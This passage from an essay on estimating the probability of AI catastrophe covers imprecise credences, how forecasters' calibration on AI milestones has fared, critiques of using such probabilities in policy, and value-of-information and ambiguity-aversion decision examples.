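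On some questions, even a range seems hard to justify. *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on whether at least 100 million people will be alive in 10,000 years. Sunstein thinks most people can say little more than that the probability is above 0% and below 100%.

No evidence can narrow a set that covers everything between 0% and 100%. Suppose our expert sees a warning sign that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A starting probability of 50% rises to 91%, 1% rises to 9%, and 0.1% rises to 1%. Every value in the range can still be reached from some starting value, so the set still covers the whole range. A set from 1% to 20% does change, to about 9% to 71%. But the evidence multiplies the odds at both ends by ten, so the odds at the top are still about 25 times the odds at the bottom. The ends she chose at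 the start can therefore keep affecting the set for a long time.

Walley accepted that someone who starts from total ignorance learns nothing, but noted that slightly narrower sets can give reasonable results. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem is widespread for people whose sets include every function compatible with their evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of credal sets avoids it. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma. A person who keeps every compatible function may be unable to learn, but if she leaves some out, her beliefs no longer seem to reflect only her evidence. This matters less to our expert than to a philosopher who wants evidence alone to settle every belief, because the expert has already relied on her own judgement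 to estimate the steps of her model.

Statisticians can start from complete ignorance if they give up updating by Bayes's theorem. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, reviews methods that do this. They start with a probability "between 0 and 1" for every hypothesis that isn't trivially true or false, and they limit how often the results would mislead if the study were repeated many times. Martin also explains a theorem that any method that turns data into an ordinary probability distribution without prior information will often give a high probability to certain false hypotheses. This is a good reason for statisticians to consider imprecise methods. But most of these methods need a statistical model that links data to the unknown quantity, and nobody has a trustworthy one for AI catastrophe.

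Norton, in *Why Not Bayes*, would drop probabilities in some cases of ignorance. He gives the doomsday argument as a warning. It uses only the world's present age to conclude that the world is ten times as likely to end now as at ten times that age. Norton thinks this strong conclusion comes from applying probabilities where nothing justifies them. In his view, sets of probabilities only hide where probability theory stops working. He may be right about complete ignorance, but our expert has some evidence and still has to compare the downsides of her options.

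### Scoring a set

For single probabilities, the Brier score is "strictly proper", meaning that a forecaster expects a better score from reporting her actual credence than from reporting anything else. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) builds on a theorem by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane that no strictly proper score exists for imprecise forecasts.

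The difficulty appears when we try to adapt the Brier score. If we score a set by its most accurate member, a set from 0% to 100% always gets a perfect score. If we score it by its least accurate member, the set from 1% to 20% gets 0.04 if no disaster happens and 0.98 if one does. Reporting a single probability of 10% would get 0.01 or 0.81, which is better in both cases, so our expert would have no reason to report her set.

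Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler propose a weaker property that a score for sets of probabilities can have. Another reply is that accuracy scores aren't the only test of a belief, and that no score will help with human extinction because nobody would be left to calculate it. The problem is more serious on short-range questions, where forecasters earn their reputations. Without a score that rewards honest reporting of ranges, we can't rank a forecaster who reports only ranges against other forecasters.

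As a compromise, Lyon (2017) adds a best guess to the range, so our expert could report 1% to 20% with a best guess of 5%. We could then score the 5% in the usual way, but she would again have a single number to defend.

### Sets and the long-range future

The dispute over using sets of probabilities now extends to how people should try to improve the distant future. *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* quotes the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who explores the idea that rationality requires imprecise credences when an action's long-run effects are very unclear. The post's own question is why we can't just estimate a joint probability distribution for the important variables and pick the action with the highest expected value.

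DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that there are many relevant futures we haven't thought of, and that our intuitions don't account for them precisely enough. He concludes that someone who cares equally about everyone, whenever they live, can't say which of two strategies has the higher expected value.

Some of the probability functions in a person's set may imply that a temporary pause in AI development lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points because researchers gain time. Others may imply that it raises the risk by 1 point because less careful developers catch up. Levi's rule then permits her to support or oppose the pause. If a new argument shifts each estimate by 0.1 points in favour of the pause, the estimates range from a 2.1-point reduction to a 0.9-point increase, and the rule still permits both choices.

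In June 2026, *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered $7,000 in prizes for responses to DiGiovanni's argument, and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional one. The following month, Vasco Grilo shared Elga's paper *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* on the Effective Altruism Forum and wrote that he agreed with it and was therefore not concerned about DiGiovanni's argument. If Elga's argument succeeds, it supports Grilo's conclusion. But it doesn't establish which sharp probability to have, and someone whose best guess is that a pause lowers the risk by a tenth of a point might read one more argument and guess that it raises the risk instead.

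A discussion of *Rule high stakes in, not out* raises a different objection. Suppose a person gives some weight to the view that ordinary good deeds also tend to have good long-run effects, and the rest to the view that we have no idea. The first view would tip the balance if "no idea" meant an average of zero, but it may not if "no idea" means a range. For example, if she gives 10% weight to a benefit of 1 point and 90% to anything from a harm of 1 point to a benefit of 2, the total runs from a harm of 0.8 to a benefit of 1.9. Whether the overall effect is good or bad is as unclear as before.

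*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* seeks a way to rank some options as better justified than others even when the probability functions in the set disagree. A critic replied that the set may contain no usable information beyond what all its functions agree on. If some functions did count for more than others, anyone using the set would have something close to the second-order weights it was meant to avoid.

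She can still reach a verdict when her range for the level of risk is wide. If basic safeguards cost $400 million instead of $2 billion, they would be better than doing nothing at any probability of the failure above 0.8%. That includes every value from 1% to 20%, so she would know that she should pay for them. But she is unsure whether the pause would help or harm, and she can't reach a verdict on it without narrowing that doubt or relying on something other than its expected effects.

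## Testing stated confidence against results

When our expert reports 5%, or a range of 1% to 20%, she is also making a claim about how much she knows. Nobody can check the 5% before the century ends. But other forecasts about AI can be checked within months or years, and forecasters have now made enough of them to compare their stated confidence with what happened.

### What a record can show

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Calibration alone doesn't make her useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated. She also needs resolution, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes as giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that don't. The Brier score, in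 which lower is better, reflects both. A forecaster who says 30% every day scores 0.21, while one who says 80% on a third of the days and 5% on the rest, and is calibrated at both, scores 0.085.

Second-order statements can be checked, though less easily. The weather forecaster who was 70% confident that the probability of rain was 30% might say she is 70% sure that it will rain on between 25% and 35% of the days she labels "30%". After a hundred such days, we can see whether she was right. One result means little, because claims made with 70% confidence should be wrong 30% of the time. We would need perhaps a hundred such claims, about rain, frost and wind, which would take 10,000 daily forecasts, and testing a third level would take a million.

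We can also check how far a credence moves, even if the event never happens. If our expert is at 5%, she should think there is at most a 10% chance that she will ever reach 50%. If she thought the chance was 20%, her average future credence would be at least 0.2 × 50% = 10%, so she should already be at 10% or higher. So if many people say 5% about unrelated questions, and a third of them pass 50% within a year, their early and late figures are inconsistent. We wouldn't know which were wrong, since the later ones might be overreactions.

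### The questions from 2022

The XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk, is a useful test because the same people forecast both near events and human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The most accurate group beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and domain experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

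Individual participants still did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and such rules do well on those until something changes, as it did in AI. The table gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

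| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of getting all four, and the experts' figures a 1 in 500 chance. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and even a calibrated forecaster should sometimes see a one-in-ten surprise. The participants also weren't sceptical of technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was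 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

The institute had hoped to learn whose views on extinction to trust, but accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk. This may mean that short-range forecasting skill is no guide to long-range skill, but the test was also weak because participants differed too little in accuracy for it to predict much about them.

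The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions and also gave AI extinction a higher probability, 3% compared with 0.38%. I would give their better results only a little weight as a reason to prefer the 3%, because a person can foresee rapid progress and expect it to go well. The results do weaken one common argument for deferring to superforecasters, that they have the better record, since they did worse on these questions.

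### Forecasts of AI in 2025 and 2026

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. The results on the MATH benchmark fell in "the far right tail" of their forecast distributions.

People who followed AI closely did better in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared forecasts from 421 people, most of them recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, with results at the end of the year. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of software repairs, they forecast 88% and the result was 80.9%. They were further off on a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, result 82%) and on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI,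 Anthropic and xAI (forecast $16 billion, result $30.4 billion).

They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate, but events given a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten, so one such event doesn't show that the forecast was too low. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a year of results didn't show which group's view of the next decade was better.

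Broader panels were too slow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard coding problems by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and a model had soon reached 33%. (That meant solving five problems out of 15, so the score is a rough measure.)

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, collects more cases. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In December 2024, the median AI researcher thought that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the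 equations of fluid flow.

Some forecasts erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment so far.

Todd attributes many of the slow forecasts to uncertainty about the trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast or slow down again, so Todd often forecast a figure about halfway between the two trends. Progress stayed fast. A forecast in the middle can be a sensible average and still miss by a wide margin whichever trend holds, and everyone who hedges this way will miss in the same direction.

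### How often the truth falls inside the range

A forecaster who gives a range for a quantity can count how often the result falls inside it. Todd did this for five panel forecasts. Three results fell inside the range and two fell outside, both because progress was faster than Todd expected. If the ranges were meant to contain the result half the time, three out of five is about right. If they were meant to contain it 80% of the time, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still have a 26% chance of getting three or fewer. It takes about 40 independent ranges to tell a true hit rate of 80% from one of 60%, and forecasts of AI progress are rarely independent.

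It may help to ask the forecaster how sure she is of her ranges. Suppose she has labelled them "80%" but, when asked, expects only 60% of them to contain the truth. Her real confidence is then 60%, and she should change the label or widen the ranges. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, an 80% range is about one and a half times as wide as a 60% range. Her answer is a second-order statement that she can use, and she can eventually check it by seeing whether her hit rate is closer to 60% or 80%.

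None of this works for our expert's range of 1% to 20%. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the outcome counts as 100% or 0%, and both lie outside her range.

### A forecast that moved within a year

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes its forecasts with ranges and revises them every few months. In December 2025 it moved its forecast for when AI would code autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches this milestone when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

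In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these forecasts for the automated coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

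The forecasters felt "somewhat more confident" than before, partly because three ways of extrapolating gave Kokotajlo similar dates. That agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because he had guessed the inputs for all three. The longer text of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows how Lifland and Halstead allowed for mistakes in the model. Lifland moved his dates later. He had done the same with an earlier model and thought it had served him well. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too high and cut it to 60%.

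Less than three months later, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August forecasts of the chance of a speed-up that large by November had all been below 4%.

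All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds that one would arrive before 2029.

If the new forecast is right, Lifland and Halstead allowed for error in the wrong direction. They could defend the size of their corrections for unknown mistakes, but they also had to choose a direction, and they based that choice partly on the last mistake. Their ranges did better than their medians. Even Lifland had left a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027, and someone with ranges this wide should expect to make large revisions occasionally.

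The 4% is stronger evidence against the model. If they had thought in August that the model had a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and that a speed-up of this size had a 30% chance in that case, seeing it should raise the probability that the model is badly wrong to about 45%. Yet one of their new methods, which gives a median of February 2027, keeps only the old model's runs that match METR's estimate, the few that got November right. Simpler extrapolations that don't depend on those runs give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

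In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are updating too quickly. METR's report is evidence that AI is automating AI research, but not that this will soon produce AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Building such AI may require data that is slow to collect. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% probability that it will exist before 2028, so we can check their forecast fairly soon.

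Our expert's estimate can change modestly when she revises her view of timing. When she gave rapid progress a 30% chance, the LEAP panel's figures came to a 4.4% risk by 2100. Doubling that chance to 60% raises the risk to 6.8%.

### The case against using these probabilities in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a trustworthy theory or her own forecasting record. They find none of these for human extinction caused by AI.

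Insurers can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers. The reference classes people suggest for AI include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and neither helps much in estimating whether we will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can use physics and observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often large ones should occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. We wouldn't believe a forecaster who announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, even if they had an excellent record of predicting elections.

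Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind if companies use them. They hold governments to a different standard because governments owe the public a justification when they restrict what people do, especially if a restriction mainly burdens some people, as with limits on releasing open AI models.

They add that no record could show that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The first is better, but we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure of seeing the difference in their logarithmic scores, and about a trillion to see it in their Brier scores.

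These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions affects their scores far more than the difference in skill does. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough with either score. If all the questions are about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. The cautious forecaster then expects ten of the events to happen, and only about five do. A larger exaggeration is even easier to catch. If a calibrated forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, the chance that none happens is only 5%.

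So we can find out whether a person exaggerates rare risks in general, at least down to about one in a thousand, but not whether she exaggerates the risk of AI catastrophe, because her record on bank failures and earthquakes may not carry over to AI. The lack of similar cases is therefore the more serious part of the objection. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who run forecasting tournaments, concede much of it in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), where they write that tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

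Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives a forecaster an infinite penalty if she says 0% and the event happens, so they think someone with a wide range will report its upper end. They explain more accurately in a footnote that she does best to report the mean. If she gives equal weight to 0.01% and 10%, the mean is about 5%. That is the right figure for a bet, even though it is far above the middle of her range on a logarithmic scale.

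### Replies to the objection

A government that declines to use a number still has to decide whether to act. Suppose a safety rule would cost $20 billion and halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The rule is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.4%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is behaving as if the chance were lower. The government may have other reasons to refuse, such as doubt that the rule would work or a principle that coercion needs firmer evidence. None of this shows that any published estimate is good, but it does mean that someone who puts the chance below 0.4% has to defend that view as much as someone who puts it above.

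Narayanan and Kapoor propose policies that suit a range of estimates and are "helpful even if the risk is negligible". That is a good reason to start with cheap measures whose other benefits justify their cost. Requiring this of every policy, however, would mean never spending anything extra to prevent extinction, which is how a government would act if it put the risk at zero.

They also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. In a comment on the essay, a reader asked how they could know this when the risk is so hard to estimate. No reference class or tested theory supports their claim about the direction of the effect either.

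Some of their advice looks worse in light of later results. They wrote that anyone who gives weight to these estimates should prefer the forecasting experts to the AI experts, but the resolved XPT questions show no general advantage for superforecasters and a clear disadvantage on AI. They also recommended forecasting AI milestones instead of extinction. Milestones are easier to check, and results so far show that many careful people expected them years too late.

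Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve, which is that an estimate of the risk may already assume that people will respond to the danger. If astronomers were sure that we would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they could put the risk of extinction from asteroids near zero, but cancelling the deflection programme because of that low figure would be a mistake. A policymaker needs the probability of catastrophe both with and without a policy, and a single p(doom) gives neither.

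### Which levels could still pass a test

Only first-level probabilities have much of a track record so far, and it covers only a few years. They deserve some trust when they are a panel's median forecast of something that changes slowly, and less when they concern the speed of AI progress. If forecasters made enough forecasts of AI revenue or benchmark scores, they could soon test their ranges and their confidence in those ranges. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away.

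AI systems could supply the many forecasts that second-level tests need. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and a program can answer 10,000 of them far more cheaply than a panel can. Alexander adds that we still have to learn how this skill declines on other kinds of questions, such as what would happen if some event occurred. How high the risk would be under a given policy is a question of that kind.

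The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he has, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he hasn't, which would barely change how much we trust one group over the other.

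## When another level would change the decision

Nobody can test most levels of doubt about an AI catastrophe, but the expert can still ask whether adding a level would change anyone's decision. If it wouldn't, she can leave it out.

### A precaution that costs 6 and prevents a loss of 100

Suppose a company uses an AI system that might cause a $100 million accident next year. A $6 million precaution would rule the accident out, so it is worth buying if the probability of an accident is above 6%. Our expert thinks the probability is 9% if the system has a hidden fault and 1% if it doesn't, and she thinks the two cases are equally likely. Her credence is the mean, 5%. The expected loss is therefore $5 million, which is less than the price of the precaution, so the company should not buy it.

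Suppose she can find out about the fault before the company decides. If the system is sound, the company does nothing and expects to lose $1 million. If the system is faulty, the company pays $6 million for the precaution. The average is $3.5 million, so finding out is worth $1.5 million. This is the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before choosing. *Hierarchical Models and Information Measures* (Cozzi, 2010) credits Raiffa and Schlaifer with an early formal treatment.

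She is also unsure of her equal weights. The supplier has built many such systems, and she thinks it equally likely that 30% or 70% of them have the fault. If she can't find out which, her credence is still 5%, and checking this system for the fault is still worth $1.5 million.

If she can learn the share but can't check the system, her credence becomes 3.4% or 6.6%. The company buys the precaution only at 6.6%, and its expected loss falls from $5 million to $4.7 million. Learning the share is therefore worth $0.3 million.

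She can add another level of uncertainty. Suppose the chance that the share is 70% is itself 70% with one training method and 30% with the other, and she doesn't know which method the supplier used.

| What she learns before the choice | Her credence afterwards | Expected loss | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | $5 million | – |
| Whether this system has the fault | 1% or 9% | $3.5 million | $1.5 million |
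| What share of the supplier's systems have it | 3.4% or 6.6% | $4.7 million | $0.3 million |
| Which training method the supplier used | 4.4% or 5.6% | $5 million | nothing |

Each row below the second gives her a weaker clue about whether this system has the fault. Learning the share helps exactly as much as a test of the system that is right 70% of the time, and learning the training method helps as much as a test that is right 58% of the time. A test can change her decision only if it is right more than 62.5% of the time, because otherwise even a bad result leaves her estimate below 6%.

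More levels matter when her credence is closer to the threshold. If the precaution cost $5 million, the three pieces of information would be worth $2 million, $0.8 million and $0.32 million, and information about higher levels would still be worth a little. If it cost $7 million, learning about the fault would be worth $1 million and the other two pieces would be worth nothing.

Some people set the threshold for acting on AI risk so low that further doubt hardly matters. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, argues that we should investigate and take precautions if there is "even a 1% chance" of developing, within a decade, a technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. Someone who accepts this threshold and puts the chance between 5% and 20% doesn't need a second level of uncertainty to decide what to do.

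A commenter replied that AI safety would be a poor choice of work even at 1%, because it isn't neglected and nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist yet. If the commenter is right that the work achieves little, the threshold has to be higher. For instance, if the company's precaution had only an even chance of working, it would be worth taking only above 12%. Checking the system for the fault would then be worth nothing, since even 9% would be too low to justify the precaution.

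### How fast to learn from an accident

The spread around the 5% also matters if the company will have to choose again next year. Suppose two analysts both say 5%, but one holds a Beta(1, 19) distribution and the other a Beta(10, 190). A Beta distribution spreads belief over every probability from 0% to 100%. Its two numbers act like counts of accidents and accident-free years, and its mean is the first divided by their sum. Each new accident adds one to the first number, and each accident-free year adds one to the second.

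In the first year both analysts advise against the precaution. If an accident then happens, the first analyst's credence rises to 2/21, or 9.5%, and the second's to 11/201, or 5.5%. The first now recommends the precaution, but the second would do so only after accidents in three successive years. If the year instead passes without an accident, their credences barely differ, at 4.8% and 5.0%.

Doubt about which distribution to use can change a later decision. A third analyst might give the two distributions equal weight. Both gave the accident a 5% chance, so the weights stay equal after it happens, and the analyst's credence rises to 7.5%, the average of 9.5% and 5.5%. Anyone who gives the Beta(1, 19) more than about 13% of the weight should recommend the precaution after one accident.

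But the third analyst doesn't have to keep track of an extra level. The two distributions average into one, with a narrow hump near 5% on top of a broader spread, and this single distribution gives the same predictions for every later year. The analyst has to keep its whole shape, though, because using a Beta distribution with the same mean instead could lead to the wrong decision after an accident.

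Nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone, so any learning has to come from other evidence, such as test results and near misses. Two people who both put the risk at 5% can still disagree about how much a serious near miss should change their estimates, and they can compare their answers before one happens.

### When waiting beats acting

So far the company has had to choose at once. Suppose instead that it can wait for a report on whether the system has the fault, and that our expert now gives the fault 70% of the weight. Her credence is 6.6%, which is above the threshold, so if the company had to decide today it should buy. If it waits, it will pay for the precaution only if the report finds the fault. Its expected loss is then

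0.3 × $1 million + 0.7 × $6 million = $4.5 million,

which is better than paying $6 million now. Someone who was certain of 6.6% would have nothing to wait for. The second level changes the decision here, even though both people have the same credence.

This assumes that the accident can't happen during the wait. If a tenth of the year's risk falls before the report arrives, waiting costs about $5.1 million and is still better. If more than about a quarter of it does, the company should buy now.

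*Personal Probabilities of Probabilities* (Marschak, 1974) reproduces the statistician Morris DeGroot's outline of several problems of this kind. An experimenter can stop and take a reward, or pay for one more observation. In one version observations are free, but each time she continues there is a fixed chance that she will have to stop after the next one and accept whatever it brings. The company would be in a similar position if the supplier might withdraw the precaution before the report came. If an accident can't happen in the meantime, the company should still wait for the report unless the chance of withdrawal is above 71%.

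Waiting can also be the cautious choice. Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish an AI model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Publishing would bring $6 million in benefits but might cause a $100 million accident, and it can't be undone. At the expert's original credence of 5%, publishing now gains $1 million on average. If the company first waits to learn whether the risk is 1% or 9%, it will publish only if the risk is 1%, when publishing gains $5 million on average. There is a 50% chance of that, so waiting gains $2.5 million on average. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay eliminates at least half of the $6 million in benefits.

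A delay that would reveal only whether the weight on 9% is 30% or 70% would be worth accepting only if it sacrificed less than a tenth of the benefits. If the company could withdraw the model completely without losing anything, and an accident was unlikely in the meantime, it could publish now and act on the report later. The case for waiting is strongest when a choice is hard to reverse and the missing fact will be known soon. For the largest AI risks, the fact may not be known in time, and then waiting only adds to the exposure.

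### Disliking the doubt itself

Some people would buy the $6 million precaution at a credence of 5% because they dislike not knowing whether the risk is 1% or 9%. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion, which is a dislike of gambles even when the odds are known.

The worst-case rule for credal sets expresses it without using weights. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep the weights. In their model a person gives every option *f* a score and picks the option with the highest one:

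score of *f* = E_μ[φ(E_π[*u*(*f*)])].

Here E stands for an average, *u* measures how good an outcome is, and π is one of the probabilities the person considers possible. She first calculates the expected value of an option under each π. She then applies an increasing function φ to each result and averages the transformed results using her second-order weights μ. If φ is a straight line, she gets the ordinary mean. If φ curves so that bad results count for more, she is averse to ambiguity.

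Suppose that φ turns an expected loss of *L* million dollars into −*L*². Doing nothing has an expected loss of $1 million or $9 million, so it scores −41, the average of −1 and −81. Buying the precaution scores −36, so our expert should buy it. She would pay up to $6.4 million, the square root of 41, although her credence is still 5%. If she knew that the risk was exactly 5%, doing nothing would score −25 and she would refuse.

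Doubt about the weights doesn't change this formula's result either. If the weight is equally likely to be 30% or 70%, the result is still −41. For the doubt to matter, she would have to dislike it separately. Even then, squaring the results once more at that level would raise the most she would pay only from $6.4 million to $6.6 million.

Ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour precautions. Suppose the risk is known to be 5%, and a new safeguard costing $1 million is equally likely to remove the risk or to backfire and raise it to 7%. Including its cost, the safeguard reduces the expected loss from $5 million to $4.5 million. But under the formula, its two possible losses, $1 million and $8 million, score −32.5 on average, compared with −25 for doing nothing, so doing nothing ranks higher. An ambiguity-averse government might reject an untried AI regulation for the same reason.

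Critics consider this aversion irrational, because a $100 million accident is just as bad whether or not its probability was known. The formula can also lead to conflicting decisions. Suppose the company has two of these systems, from different suppliers and with unrelated faults. If it evaluates them separately, each precaution is worth buying, for a total of $12 million. If it evaluates them together, doing nothing has an expected loss of 2, 10, 10 or 18 million dollars, which scores −132. Buying one precaution scores −137 and buying both scores −144, so the best choice under the formula is to buy neither.

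A defender can answer that the company should always consider its risks together. Unrelated doubts then mostly cancel, and the aversion mainly affects doubts that many risks share or that are too large to spread. This is a fair reply, so the aversion could still matter for a global AI catastrophe. But the extra caution then comes from φ, which describes what a person dislikes. If our expert raised her credence from 5% to 6.4% to express that caution, she would misreport her belief, and anyone who applied their own caution to her figure would count caution twice.

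### Why levels above the second usually fade

The third level added little in these examples and is hard to detect from a person's bets. In the discussion that Marschak collected, the worry was that nobody can settle a bet on the contents of an urn that stays sealed. Marschak's answer was to infer a person's beliefs about the contents from their bets on balls drawn from the urn. If our expert would bet on an accident at 5%, and the only possible values are 1% and 9%, her weight on 9% must be (5 − 1) / (9 − 1), or 50%.

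Her bets on this system can't show whether she doubts the 50%, because someone who is certain of it will accept the same odds as someone who thinks it could be 30% or 70%, on one accident or on any series of accidents. The psychologist Ward Edwards replied to Marschak that one could empty the urn and count. Counting works for a real urn and for a supplier's share of faulty systems, but not for a third-order probability of an AI catastrophe.

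The third level can change a decision when several similar cases depend on the same unknown. Suppose engineers examine two other systems from the same supplier and find the fault in both. Someone certain that half the supplier's systems are faulty learns nothing about the company's own system, and stays at 5%. Our expert, who thought the share might be 30% or 70%, now leans towards 70%. Her credence rises to 6.1%, so she should recommend the precaution.

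Statisticians use hierarchical models for such problems. The lowest level describes the data, the next describes the quantities behind the data, and each further level describes the one below it. Cozzi explains a theorem by Goel and DeGroot, which holds that the data can't change our beliefs about one level more than our beliefs about the level below, because the data can affect a higher level only through the levels in between. The theorem applies to a broad class of ways to measure the distance between our beliefs before and after seeing the data.

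The company's problem has this structure. An accident would raise the probability that the system has the fault from 50% to 90%, the probability that the supplier's share is 70% from 50% to 66%, and the probability of the worse training method from 50% to 56%. Even if engineers took the system apart and confirmed the fault, the probability of the 70% share would rise only to 70%.

Goel and DeGroot's theorem is about the amount of information, not how useful it is. Cozzi repeats the mathematician Alfréd Rényi's remark that the answers to "Do you like cheese?" and "Would you marry me?" carry essentially the same amount of information. If the company had to decide whether to drop the supplier, the share of faulty systems would matter more than the state of any single one, so our expert should spend her time on that level.

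The statistician I. J. Good, who promoted hierarchical models, put probabilities on probabilities because he thought an exact figure, such as a 0.304657 probability of rain, was hardly realistic. In a letter classifying Bayesians, he placed himself among those who use a third level as "a convenient technique for making judgments". He often replaced the top level with the single value that best fitted the data.

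*Bayesian Statistics* (Bernardo, DeGroot and colleagues, 1980) includes a debate about this practice from a meeting in Valencia. Good granted that higher-level probabilities are vaguer and more controversial, but held that "the higher the type the less the woolliness matters". Dennis Lindley objected that there is only one type of probability, and that the levels are only a way to model a single coherent view. The two positions are compatible in practice. A person can use a third level to work out her second-level distribution and then discard the third level, as the third analyst did with the two Beta distributions.

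Tom Leonard gave a more serious warning at the same meeting. In one of Good's models, the data can't rule out extremely large values of a top-level quantity, because they all fit about equally well. A tiny change to the prior far out in that range can substantially alter the final answer. Good replied that he had long known this, and that ridiculous priors can outweigh any evidence at any level. He was right that this is no reason to give up hierarchical models, but a person who doesn't examine the top level may not notice that her prior is ridiculous.

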